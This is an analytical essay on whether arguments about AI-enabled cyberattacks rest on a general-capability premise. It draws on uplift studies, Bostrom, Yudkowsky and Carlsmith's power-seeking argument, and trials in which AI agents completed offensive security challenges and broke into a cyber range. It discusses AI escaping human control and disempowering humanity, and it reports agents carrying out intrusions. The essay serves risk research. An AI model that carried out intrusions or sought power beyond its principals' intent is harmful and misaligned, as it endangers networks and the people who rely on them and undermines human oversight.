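# Autonomous cyberattacks and the general-capability premise in AI misuse arguments

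## How the uplift argument avoids claims about general intelligence

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to do harm. Much of the writing about it deals with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the usual worry is that an AI model will give an attacker specialised knowledge that few people have. This argument requires only that the model contain the right knowledge, so it does not have to claim that the model is generally intelligent.

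The uplift argument is harder to apply to a system that breaks into a computer network by itself. Such a system has to plan over many steps, recover from errors and cope with machines it has not encountered before. In older misuse arguments, the human attacker did these things. Arguments about AI misuse may therefore now depend on a *general-capability premise*, which is that the AI is competent across many kinds of task and not only in one domain. The best-known arguments that use this premise are about whether an AI might escape human control altogether, not about misuse.

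### The premise in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The literature on superintelligence introduced generality and autonomy together. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing. Bostrom allowed that specialised superintelligences might be feasible but set them aside. He thought it better to regard a general superintelligence as an autonomous agent than as a tool, because it would make its own plans.

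The later book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2016; first edition 2014), kept the premise that the danger arises if machine brains surpass human brains "in general intelligence". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes among the premises of the central argument that such a system could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. This is the premise that requires general intelligence. A program that excelled only at finding software flaws could do a great deal of damage, but it is hard to see how it would end up controlling everything. Hacking is one of several powers the book discusses. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists it with strategising, social manipulation and technology research.

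Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other main early source, relied on I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had safety measures ready. They admitted that they did not know how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and so could not be confident that one would arrive within a few decades. They argued for acting anyway because the stakes were so large.

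Critics found this vague, speculative, or both. Some complained that Bostrom's book doesn't define intelligence. One forum commenter looked for a stated argument in Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* and found little resembling one. The closest passage the commenter found was Yudkowsky's concession that no statistics or precise model can quantify the risk. Policy researchers sometimes declined to engage at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) excluded "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper on AI models that anyone can download.

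None of these complaints refutes the premise. But before discussing the danger, anyone who used the premise had to defend a forecast about machines that did not yet exist.

### The uplift argument

*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from having an AI system. The argument built on it is short:

1. Some harmful acts are rare partly because they take expertise that few people have.
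2. An AI model supplies part of that expertise to whoever asks for it.
3. Some people who want to commit such acts lack only that expertise.
4. Therefore the model raises the risk that someone will commit them.

The second premise requires only *domain knowledge*, the things a specialist knows about one field, in a form that a non-specialist can use. A sufficiently good reference book would satisfy it. The model does not need goals or plans of its own, or skill at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry or running a company.

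The third premise is the weak one, mostly because of the word "only". Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, in which case the obstacles that matter come later. The historical evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), one of the first papers to set out the biological version of the argument, discusses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and still failed, possibly because of gaps in knowledge that a chatbot could fill, though Sandbrink added that the cult failed for other reasons too. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had plenty of experts but were held back partly by the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret, which a model that answers questions does little to reduce.

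The quantity in the conclusion has a simple formula. For an attacker of skill *s*,

U(s) = P(success | s, with the AI) − P(success | s, without the AI).

Uplift is measured against what the attacker could do without the AI but with everything else available, such as search engines, textbooks and existing software. If the attacker could have found the same answer in an afternoon of searching, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that proposes to measure uplift this way, by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. The developer promised to act on "material" uplift but gave no figure for what counts as material.

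Some organisations use "uplift" more loosely than the formula defines it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

*Marginal risk* applies the same subtraction to society as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues defined the marginal risk of downloadable models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. In their six-step procedure, an analyst names the threat and the attacker, establishes the existing risk, establishes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and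 states the assumptions. They checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low as of February 2024, partly because attackers had owned automated tools for years. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the comparison with closed models and existing technology, and criticises most evaluations for not making it systematically.

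### A worked example, and what it leaves to the human

The numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that, to succeed, an attacker must both know what to do and carry it out, and that the AI improves only the attacker's knowledge.

| Attacker | Knows what to do, without AI | Knows what to do, with AI | Carries it through, if the knowledge is there | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
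|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| Expert | 95% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 80% | 4 points |

As differences, the two uplifts are nearly equal. As ratios they are far apart, since the novice's chances have gone up sixfold and the expert's by about a twentieth. Numbers of people matter as well. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each try once, the model adds 50 successful novice attacks and less than half of one expert attack. (An expert's attack may of course do far more damage.)

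In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used human and simulated experts to estimate yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the harm per success. In seven of their nine attack scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage, and no single factor accounted for the rise. An AI can therefore add to risk by making attempts cheaper, even if it doesn't improve any attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

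The fourth column of the table is the most important here. Carrying an attack through means choosing a goal, making a plan, noticing when a step has failed and improvising an alternative. In the uplift argument, the human does all of this. The formula has no separate term for it because *s*, which is the same on both sides of the subtraction, already includes it. The human's ability to carry the attack through also limits how much a model can help. Even a model with perfect knowledge would raise the hypothetical novice only to 20%, and going higher would require improving that ability.

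Real assistance is messier than the table, because advice can help or hinder execution. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in February 2024, describes a small experiment from June 2023 with examples of both. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search to help them. ChatGPT made them much faster at producing simple commands. It helped less with open-ended problems, and the novices could not tell when it was wrong. It once returned a string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. A wrong value from ChatGPT misled one participant for more than an hour. Four people are too few to measure anything, but in these failures the model supplied a step that the user could not check or work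 around.

The human also chose the goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the AI's capability as itself "value neutral" and risky only through what some actor intends and does.

### The biological studies and the Senate testimony of 2023

The uplift argument took its familiar form in the summer of 2023, mainly in discussions of biology. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave students with no scientific training one hour with chatbots to see whether the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They concluded that such models would make dangerous biology accessible even to people with little or no laboratory training. Sandbrink pointed out that no second group had tried to find the same information on the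 internet, so the exercise did not show how much the chatbots added. Two later studies, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, made that comparison and found no significant increase in access to the relevant information. Those studies tested the models of the time and measured access to information rather than completed attacks.

Sandbrink's paper is good evidence that the argument can do without generality, since half of it concerns narrow systems called biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argues that these tools increase the maximum harm that sophisticated groups could cause, whereas language models lower the barriers to misuse for everybody else. Breadth matters somewhat for language models, because a chatbot can combine knowledge from several disciplines for someone who has mastered none of them. But a chatbot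 can have this broad knowledge without being able to do the work itself. Sandbrink describes autonomous science, in which an AI would split a project into pieces and instruct laboratory robots, as a longer-term possibility. Sandbrink called the risks as a whole "still largely speculative", so the charge against Bostrom and Yudkowsky applied here as well, although in this case a controlled trial could settle a good part of the question.

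In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presented the argument to the United States Senate. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped the risks by when they would arise. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks were two to three years away (mid-2025 to mid-2026) and consisted mainly of misuse, as AI would become much better at science and engineering and people could then use it for large-scale destruction. Long-term risks came from autonomy. Most AI systems were still "passive and merely converse with users", Amodei wrote, and systems that acted on the world directly would be harder to control.

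The biological case in the testimony follows the numbered premises closely. Some steps in causing biological harm take knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months to test the models then available, and found that they could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolation suggested that models might fill in "all the missing pieces" in two to three years. Amodei suspected that similar misuse was possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains.

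Amodei therefore put cyberattacks in the medium-term group, giving knowledge as the reason, and put autonomy in the long-term group. An AI that carries out a cyberattack by itself belongs in both. Amodei touched on this overlap in his paragraph on long-term risks, where he mentioned that people might misuse highly autonomous systems, but he did not develop the point in the testimony.

### Avoiding the premise or not needing it

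The uplift argument could easily be read as a tactic by people who worried about superintelligence and wanted a more respectable argument. Amodei's testimony comes nearest to confirming that reading. In it, Amodei grants that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", says that they are hard to approach through policy because they are abstract and distant, and proposes to address nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". Amodei chose this emphasis deliberately, with legislators in mind.

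Amodei still expects broad capability in his testimony. He calls the long-term risks at least potentially real and mentions having signed a public statement about them. His medium-term forecast also assumes rapid progress across "broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". He predicts that the dangerous knowledge will come from this broad capability, but the uplift argument does not depend on that prediction and would apply equally to a model that had learned only biology.

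The simpler explanation seems right for the others. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately excluded takeover scenarios, but they did so to limit the scope of a paper on downloadable models. Sandbrink and DFRLab both discussed autonomy but treated it as a later or separate matter. They had a practical reason to, since models in 2023 did not yet act reliably by themselves. DFRLab cited a test that year of 27 models in which the best, GPT-4, completed 42% of command-line tasks when it had to act by itself, and concluded that there was not yet evidence of a language model completing several phases of an attack without human intervention. An argument about dangerous advice did not need to assume that models could act competently, because they could already give useful advice.

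### From advice to action

The passive systems in Amodei's testimony answered questions. An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools in a loop and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that provides its tools, a memory and a procedure to follow. The same model can be a chatbot in one scaffold and an agent in another.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, and an *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw to make the software do something unauthorised. Turning a known vulnerability into an exploit takes further work, and an exploit is usually only one step of an intrusion. The attacker also has to find a target beforehand, and afterwards move through the network, avoid detection and reach the goal of the attack.

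Researchers test agents on these skills in two main settings. A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range* is a simulated network where an agent can safely carry out an attack with many linked steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, notes that capture-the-flag tasks give the agent an explicit objective, which real attackers often lack, and that its training data may have included published solutions. The Forum considers ranges more realistic but notes that they may have no defenders.

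Neither setting measures uplift, which requires a trial comparing human participants who have the AI with participants who don't. When an agent works through a cyber range alone, there is no human attacker whose skill *s* can be held fixed, and the score also reflects the agent's planning and recovery, which a person handles in the uplift argument.

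## The argument that autonomous attack brings the premise back

When an agent carries out a whole intrusion by itself, the abilities that the uplift argument left to the human have to come from somewhere else. The main ones are planning over many steps, recovering from errors and adapting to unfamiliar surroundings, which together make up *agentic competence*. The *restoration claim* is that misuse arguments about autonomous attack need the general-capability premise that uplift arguments did without. It runs as follows:

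1. In the uplift argument, the human attacker supplies the agentic competence.
2. In an autonomous attack, the human attacker is absent.
3. So the AI must supply the agentic competence.
4. Agentic competence is a general capability.
5. So an argument about autonomous attack needs a general-capability premise.

### Who supplies the competence

Premise 1 is true of the uplift argument, but it doesn't specify how much agentic competence an attack requires. Some attacks require almost none, such as those by worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and have spread for decades without any ability to plan. The restoration claim can therefore apply only to attacks in which something fails or the attacking system encounters something unfamiliar.

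The human in premise 2 is rarely absent altogether. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines these agents as AI systems that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns by themselves, about as well as today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers. They handle every phase of an attack "without meaningful human direction". Because of the word "meaningful", the definition can still cover an agent whose user picks the victim, starts the agent and comes back later for the results. That user supplies a goal but does no planning or recovery, which is enough to satisfy premise 2. The definition also requires a high level of skill, so it excludes an agent that works alone but only as well as a mediocre criminal. The restoration claim would still apply to that agent.

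Step 3 does not quite follow, because the scaffold could supply some of the competence, for instance by retrying failed steps. If we count the scaffold as part of the AI, this objection no longer applies, but then the competence belongs to the whole system, and a good result is weaker evidence about the model.

The last step has a different problem. Even if agentic competence is general, so that an AI able to attack alone has a general capability, an argument about autonomous attack doesn't have to assume that generality. Similarly, an argument that a certain burglar might rob a house in Leeds assumes that the burglar can walk. Walking is a very general ability, since anyone who can walk in Leeds can also walk in Lima, but the argument needs no premise about Lima. An argument about autonomous attack needs the premise that the AI can plan, recover and adapt well enough inside computer networks.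 The AI may also be competent at other tasks, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that.

Wider competence would matter if no AI could have agentic competence in networks without also having it elsewhere. A sceptic could then infer that an AI that is very bad at long tasks outside computing cannot carry out intrusions alone. The restoration claim has force only if Premise 4 is true in this strict form.

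### Four meanings of "general capability"

The phrase "general capability" can mean at least four things. It can mean breadth, or competence across most cognitive tasks, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It can also mean agentic competence. People also use it for a system's ability to improve itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and for its having goals that no user gave it.

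| Meaning | Needed for uplift? | Needed for an autonomous attack that a person orders? | Needed for an AI to escape human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth across most cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes, in Bostrom's version |
| Agentic competence | Only in the human | Yes, within computer networks | Yes |
| Power to improve itself | No | No | Yes, in Yudkowsky's version |
| Goals of its own | No | No | Usually |

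An attacker who orders an intrusion has already chosen the goal. The agent will set itself smaller goals along the way, such as getting access to a particular machine, but these serve the attacker's goal. It can also finish the job without improving itself. Whether it needs breadth is less clear, because an intruder meets many kinds of material inside a network, but it does not need unrelated skills such as composing music.

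The restoration claim depends on this ambiguity. Premise 4 sounds right because planning and recovering from errors are useful almost everywhere. The conclusion sounds momentous because "general capability" suggests breadth, self-improvement and independent goals, which made the older arguments speculative. The ambiguity also lets someone worried about superintelligence present a successful intrusion as a sign that it is close, and lets someone who thinks superintelligence is fantasy dismiss the intrusion.

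### What a more dangerous system would need

Even an argument about AI taking control from humanity doesn't need most of the table's last column. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued from six premises that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. His argument concerns systems with three properties.

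*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. He did not think this condition required human-level AI, superintelligence or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve an objective. *Strategic awareness* means that this world model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

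His examples separate planning from breadth. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, counts as an agentic planner. So does the Go program AlphaGo, although it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count, since it does not choose its output to achieve anything. The difference between a chatbot that describes an attack and an agent that carries one out is similar.

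AlphaGo is also a counterexample to part of premise 4, since it plans very well but only plays Go. However, it never has to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, which is the part of agentic competence where breadth seems most likely to matter.

Carlsmith explicitly did not assume that the system can modify itself or that its objectives are long-term. A system may have no objective at all until someone gives it a task. An attack agent needs even less. It has to be good enough at intrusion to succeed, which may be well short of the best humans. To avoid detection, it has to anticipate what the defenders of one network will do, but it doesn't need to understand the consequences of having power over people in general. It can also be perfectly obedient. The harm in Carlsmith's argument comes from systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, whereas in misuse the attacker intends the harm, and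 an agent that reliably follows orders is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

If disempowering humanity does not require ability across most tasks, breaking into a company should not either. But Carlsmith said he was erring towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and that some systems meeting them might not be very threatening. His preferred, more precise threshold was machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That again requires broad ability, though he thought the threat could arise without it.

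### The same charge against the argument for existential risk

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) made a similar complaint about the standard argument for existential risk from AI. They reconstructed that argument from two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accepted both premises but thought they used "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which resembles the human kind and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid.

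Müller and Cannon considered whether instrumental intelligence alone could support both premises, and objected to the idea. A chess program finds the best move within what they called a frame, in this case the board, and doesn't represent anything beyond it. To threaten the world, it would have to step outside that frame and consider, for example, its electricity supply. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They asked why an AI that can widen its frame as the general does would stop short of asking whether its goals are any good.

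Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that reflects on its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and that standard is its present goal. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips would compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the one it had. Häggström allowed that objective moral truths, if they exist, might complicate this, but still thought the argument worth taking seriously.

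An attack agent falls somewhere between the soldier and the general. When a route into the network turns out to be closed, it has to rethink the problem, but it does not have to consider whether the attack is worth making. Häggström seems to be right on this point. A burglar who finds the door locked and tries a window has widened the frame without considering the ethics of burglary. The misuse argument is also less open to objection than the existential-risk argument, because it requires only an agent that will accept a particular goal from a particular person, not a thesis about every level of intelligence and every goal. Being able to reflect on goals does not rule out such an agent, since human criminals can do so as well as anyone and some of them still attack hospitals.

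Müller and Cannon said that their objection does not apply to misuse. They said highly capable instrumental AI could still cause significant damage "if designed or used badly", and that this might even be a catastrophic risk.

Their method can still expose the weak point in the claim that autonomous attack brings the premise back. Step 3 establishes a need for competence inside computer networks, but the conclusion is about competence across many kinds of task. Premise 4 must connect the two for the argument to work, and in its everyday sense (planning is useful everywhere) it does not.

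### General over networks but not over everything

The idea of an agent that is general over networks and nothing else may sound contradictory. A formula from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, shows that it is not. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

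Here π is the agent. An environment μ is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

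The formula separates several of the meanings in the table. The agent's task is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so the agent needs no goals of its own. It can also score well without modifying itself. An agent raises its score by doing reasonably well in many environments. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example of a specialist. It has a very high V in one fairly complicated environment and a low V everywhere else, so its Υ is very low. They compared it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude program would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it has the higher Υ because it gets some benefit from regularities in a vast number of environments.

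To measure generality over networks alone, let C be the set of environments that are computer networks, with a reward for reaching the attacker's goal. Then

Υ_C(π) = (1/W) · Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in C,

where W is the total weight of the environments in C. Dividing by W keeps the score between 0 and 1. Because V never exceeds 1, performance in networks can add at most W to an agent's overall Υ. W is small, since even a modest office network takes a long program to describe, and environments that complicated share only a little of the total weight. An agent could therefore be perfect in every network and still have a low Υ.

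In an invented example, networks have a total weight of 0.001 and everything else 0.999. The one-network specialist has mastered a single network that accounts for a hundredth of C's weight.

| Agent | Score over networks (Υ_C) | Average score elsewhere | Overall Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network generalist | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| All-rounder, weak at networks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| One-network specialist | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00001 |

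An attacker would want the network generalist, although its overall score is only a tenth of the all-rounder's. The one-network specialist shows why knowing one system thoroughly is not enough for autonomous attack.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate the exact Υ of a real agent. Neither problem affects the point about networks, which holds for any weighting that does not give networks most of the weight. For security purposes, it would make more sense to weight each network by how often an attacker is likely to meet one like it.

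This shows only that a pure network generalist is possible. Real networks are full of material that has little to do with computing, such as emails, staff manuals and invoices, and an intruder who cannot understand it is at a disadvantage. Whether anyone could build an agent that handles all of this but is competent at nothing else depends on how skills work.

### Is planning a skill or a kind of knowledge?

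The strongest objection to premise 4 is that planning skill may be specific to a domain. An agent may plan well inside networks because of what it knows about networks. Its success would then not be evidence of competence at anything else, and the misuse argument would still rest on domain knowledge, as it did in 2023, though the AI would need far more of it.

Researchers in AI and psychology argued about this for decades. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, set out to find general methods. Their first success, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), was the Logic Theorist, which proved a theorem in 1956 using methods and knowledge specific to propositional logic. They then attempted a General Problem Solver that would work across many domains. Newell called the methods such a program relies on *weak methods*. They apply to almost any problem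 because they assume almost nothing about it. Means-ends analysis, for example, compares the current situation with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference.

The theory behind this work is called heuristic search. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes how it works: a person facing an unfamiliar problem tentatively chooses an action, imagines the outcome, judges it, and backs up to try something else if it looks bad. That is a fair description of planning and error recovery, and it mentions no particular domain. Ohlsson judged that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. Heuristic search survived as the central theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems, but it has a serious gap because it does not explain where people get their picture of the problem or their sense of which actions are promising. Domain knowledge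 is an obvious candidate for the source of both.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued for the *knowledge principle*: a system performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of the task's domain. They thought only a small part of this knowledge could carry over to other domains without losing most of its power.

Their best illustration is Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one formula with 20 carbon atoms, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds reduced this to 14,715,814, and knowledge of mass spectra and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single structure, so it no longer mattered how cleverly the program searched.

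Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and suggested that strategies for reasoning are just more pieces of knowledge. Premise 4 could still be true if they are right, because knowing when to abandon a failing approach could count as knowledge and still apply to chemistry, burglary and network intrusion.

The same paper contains a good reply to the objection. The expert systems of the time, programs built from a specialist's rules, were brittle, performing very well up to the limits of their knowledge and failing completely beyond them. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might diagnose measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum contrasted this with an engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit, who falls back on general electronics, then on analogies with water pipes, and finally on switching it off and on or hitting it. Their *breadth hypothesis* is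 that coping with unexpected situations often takes increasingly general knowledge, or analogies from distant fields. They expected the same difficulty when people tried to join many expert systems together, because the "glue" between specialised parts would need broad common knowledge. An attack with many linked steps, each handled by a specialised tool, seems to present this difficulty.

They admitted that they had weaker evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle, which is why they called breadth a hypothesis. They also expected that people would have to write the common knowledge down by hand, which would take one person about two centuries. Language models have since learned much of it from ordinary text. An attack agent built on such a model has breadth whether or not the attack requires it, so it is hard to tell how much the breadth contributes.

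The psychologists Perkins and Salomon (1989) reviewed the dispute in *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* and concluded that strong specialists and strong generalists had both oversimplified, and that general strategies and specialised knowledge work closely together. Global Cognition, a website that summarises the paper, reports their view that general skills protect against the brittle competence that comes from knowing only one subject. In *Rocky Roads to Transfer*, Salomon and Perkins described two routes by which people carry a skill beyond the setting where they learned it. On the low road, extensive and varied practice makes the skill so automatic that a new situation triggers it, while on the high road people transfer the skill deliberately.

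Later work gives the generalists a little more support. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* examined how psychologists design and interpret experiments. The psychologists used many skills that were not specific to their field, and bright undergraduates lacked many of those skills. So a general skill can still take years to learn. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, suggests why both camps found evidence. He treated means-ends problem solving as a general feature of human thought, but thought it was also necessary to explain how practice strengthens particular rules. On that view, general problem solving can become a specialised skill.

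All of this evidence about skill transfer comes from people, and AI models learn very differently, so it can only suggest what to investigate in AI models. I expect the strict form of premise 4 to be false for routine attacks, where an agent can rely mostly on stored knowledge of similar networks. It becomes more plausible the less the target resembles anything the agent has encountered.

 The performance of models that had no training on cyber tasks bears directly on this question.

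### If the premise is now an observation

Suppose the objection fails and autonomous attack does need a general-capability premise. That premise would harm the argument only if it were still as doubtful as it was when Bostrom and Yudkowsky relied on it. An extra premise multiplies an argument's probability by the probability of that premise, given the other premises. A speculative premise with a probability of 20% therefore cuts the support for the conclusion to a fifth, while a well-observed one at 98% reduces it by only 2%.

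A solved capture-the-flag task is weak evidence, partly because it may involve few steps. An attack with many linked steps, on a network the agent had not seen, would be better evidence if some steps failed and the agent found a way around them. Without such failures, the attack would not show whether the agent can recover from obstacles.

Observers would also need to know how much of the work the model did, rather than people or the scaffold. This requires a record of every human intervention and a test of the same scaffold with a weaker model, to see how much less often the attack succeeds. Observers would also need a success rate over repeated attempts. The rate need not be high, since an attacker who can cheaply try a thousand times may be content with a few successes.

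Evidence of this sort would show that models can act competently as agents within computer networks, which is all the misuse argument requires. To support the strict form of premise 4, researchers would also have to test the same models on long tasks outside computing and see whether the two abilities rise and fall together. Even a strong correlation would be ambiguous if developers had trained each new model on more of everything, including cyber tasks.

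None of these tests would show that an agent can improve itself or has goals of its own. If an agent breaks into a network on a person's orders, that is not evidence of what it would do without orders.

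## The same tasks attempted by people with chatbots and by agents

If the human attacker used to supply the agentic competence, an agent should succeed at attacks that people with a chatbot cannot finish. RAND has tested agents and people with chatbots on the same security challenges. The results fit this prediction but also fit other explanations.

### People with chatbots

The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked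 without AI.

The challenges included three complete attack chains, on which uplift from AI was generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these speed differences were not significant either.

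A trial of this size could easily fail to confirm a gain large enough to matter. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it (invented numbers). The margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to nearly 40 points. Results on the harder chains are less ambiguous, because if almost nobody in either group finishes, the AI cannot have helped much with finishing.

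AI may still have helped people get further before they failed. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted steps instead of completed attacks. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had code written by AI models from mid-2025 got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The researchers divided each task into substeps and had experts check that these were feasible, so they may have done some of the planning a real attacker would have to do.

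In the RAND trial, too, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this *onboarding* uplift, meaning that the AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with *execution* uplift, which would have improved performance throughout the chain.

The distinction matters because the chances of passing successive steps multiply. In a hypothetical chain of six steps, a novice with a 40% chance of passing the first step and a 60% chance at each of the other five has a 0.4 × 0.6⁵, or about 3%, chance of finishing. A chatbot that doubles the chance at the first step to 80% raises the chance of finishing to only about 6%. A chatbot that instead raises the chance at each later step to 80% raises the chance of finishing to about 13%.

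However, the trial may understate execution uplift. If AI gets weaker novices past the first step, the AI group at the second step includes people who would otherwise have dropped out, and their later failures make the AI look less useful than it was.

### An agent on the same challenges

In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had had eight hours. The model usage cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

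The study's title mentions novices, but the researchers ran the agent themselves. They infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results. That seems plausible given how simple the prompts were, though a novice might not notice that a process had hung. One model also started from progress another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. At least one of the attacks might therefore have taken longer on a fresh machine.

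Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag tasks may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models, and they recommend tests with active defenders. Agents have since completed harder tasks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network with no planted attack path.

### What else changed between the studies

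Onboarding uplift is consistent with two explanations. The chatbots of 2025 may already have had enough knowledge, and people failed because they could not carry out the advice. Or the chatbots may have had the elementary knowledge for the start of a chain but lacked the specialised knowledge for the later steps, which the newer models may have had. The simple prompts in the second study show that the operator did not supply this specialised knowledge, but they do not show that the older models had it.

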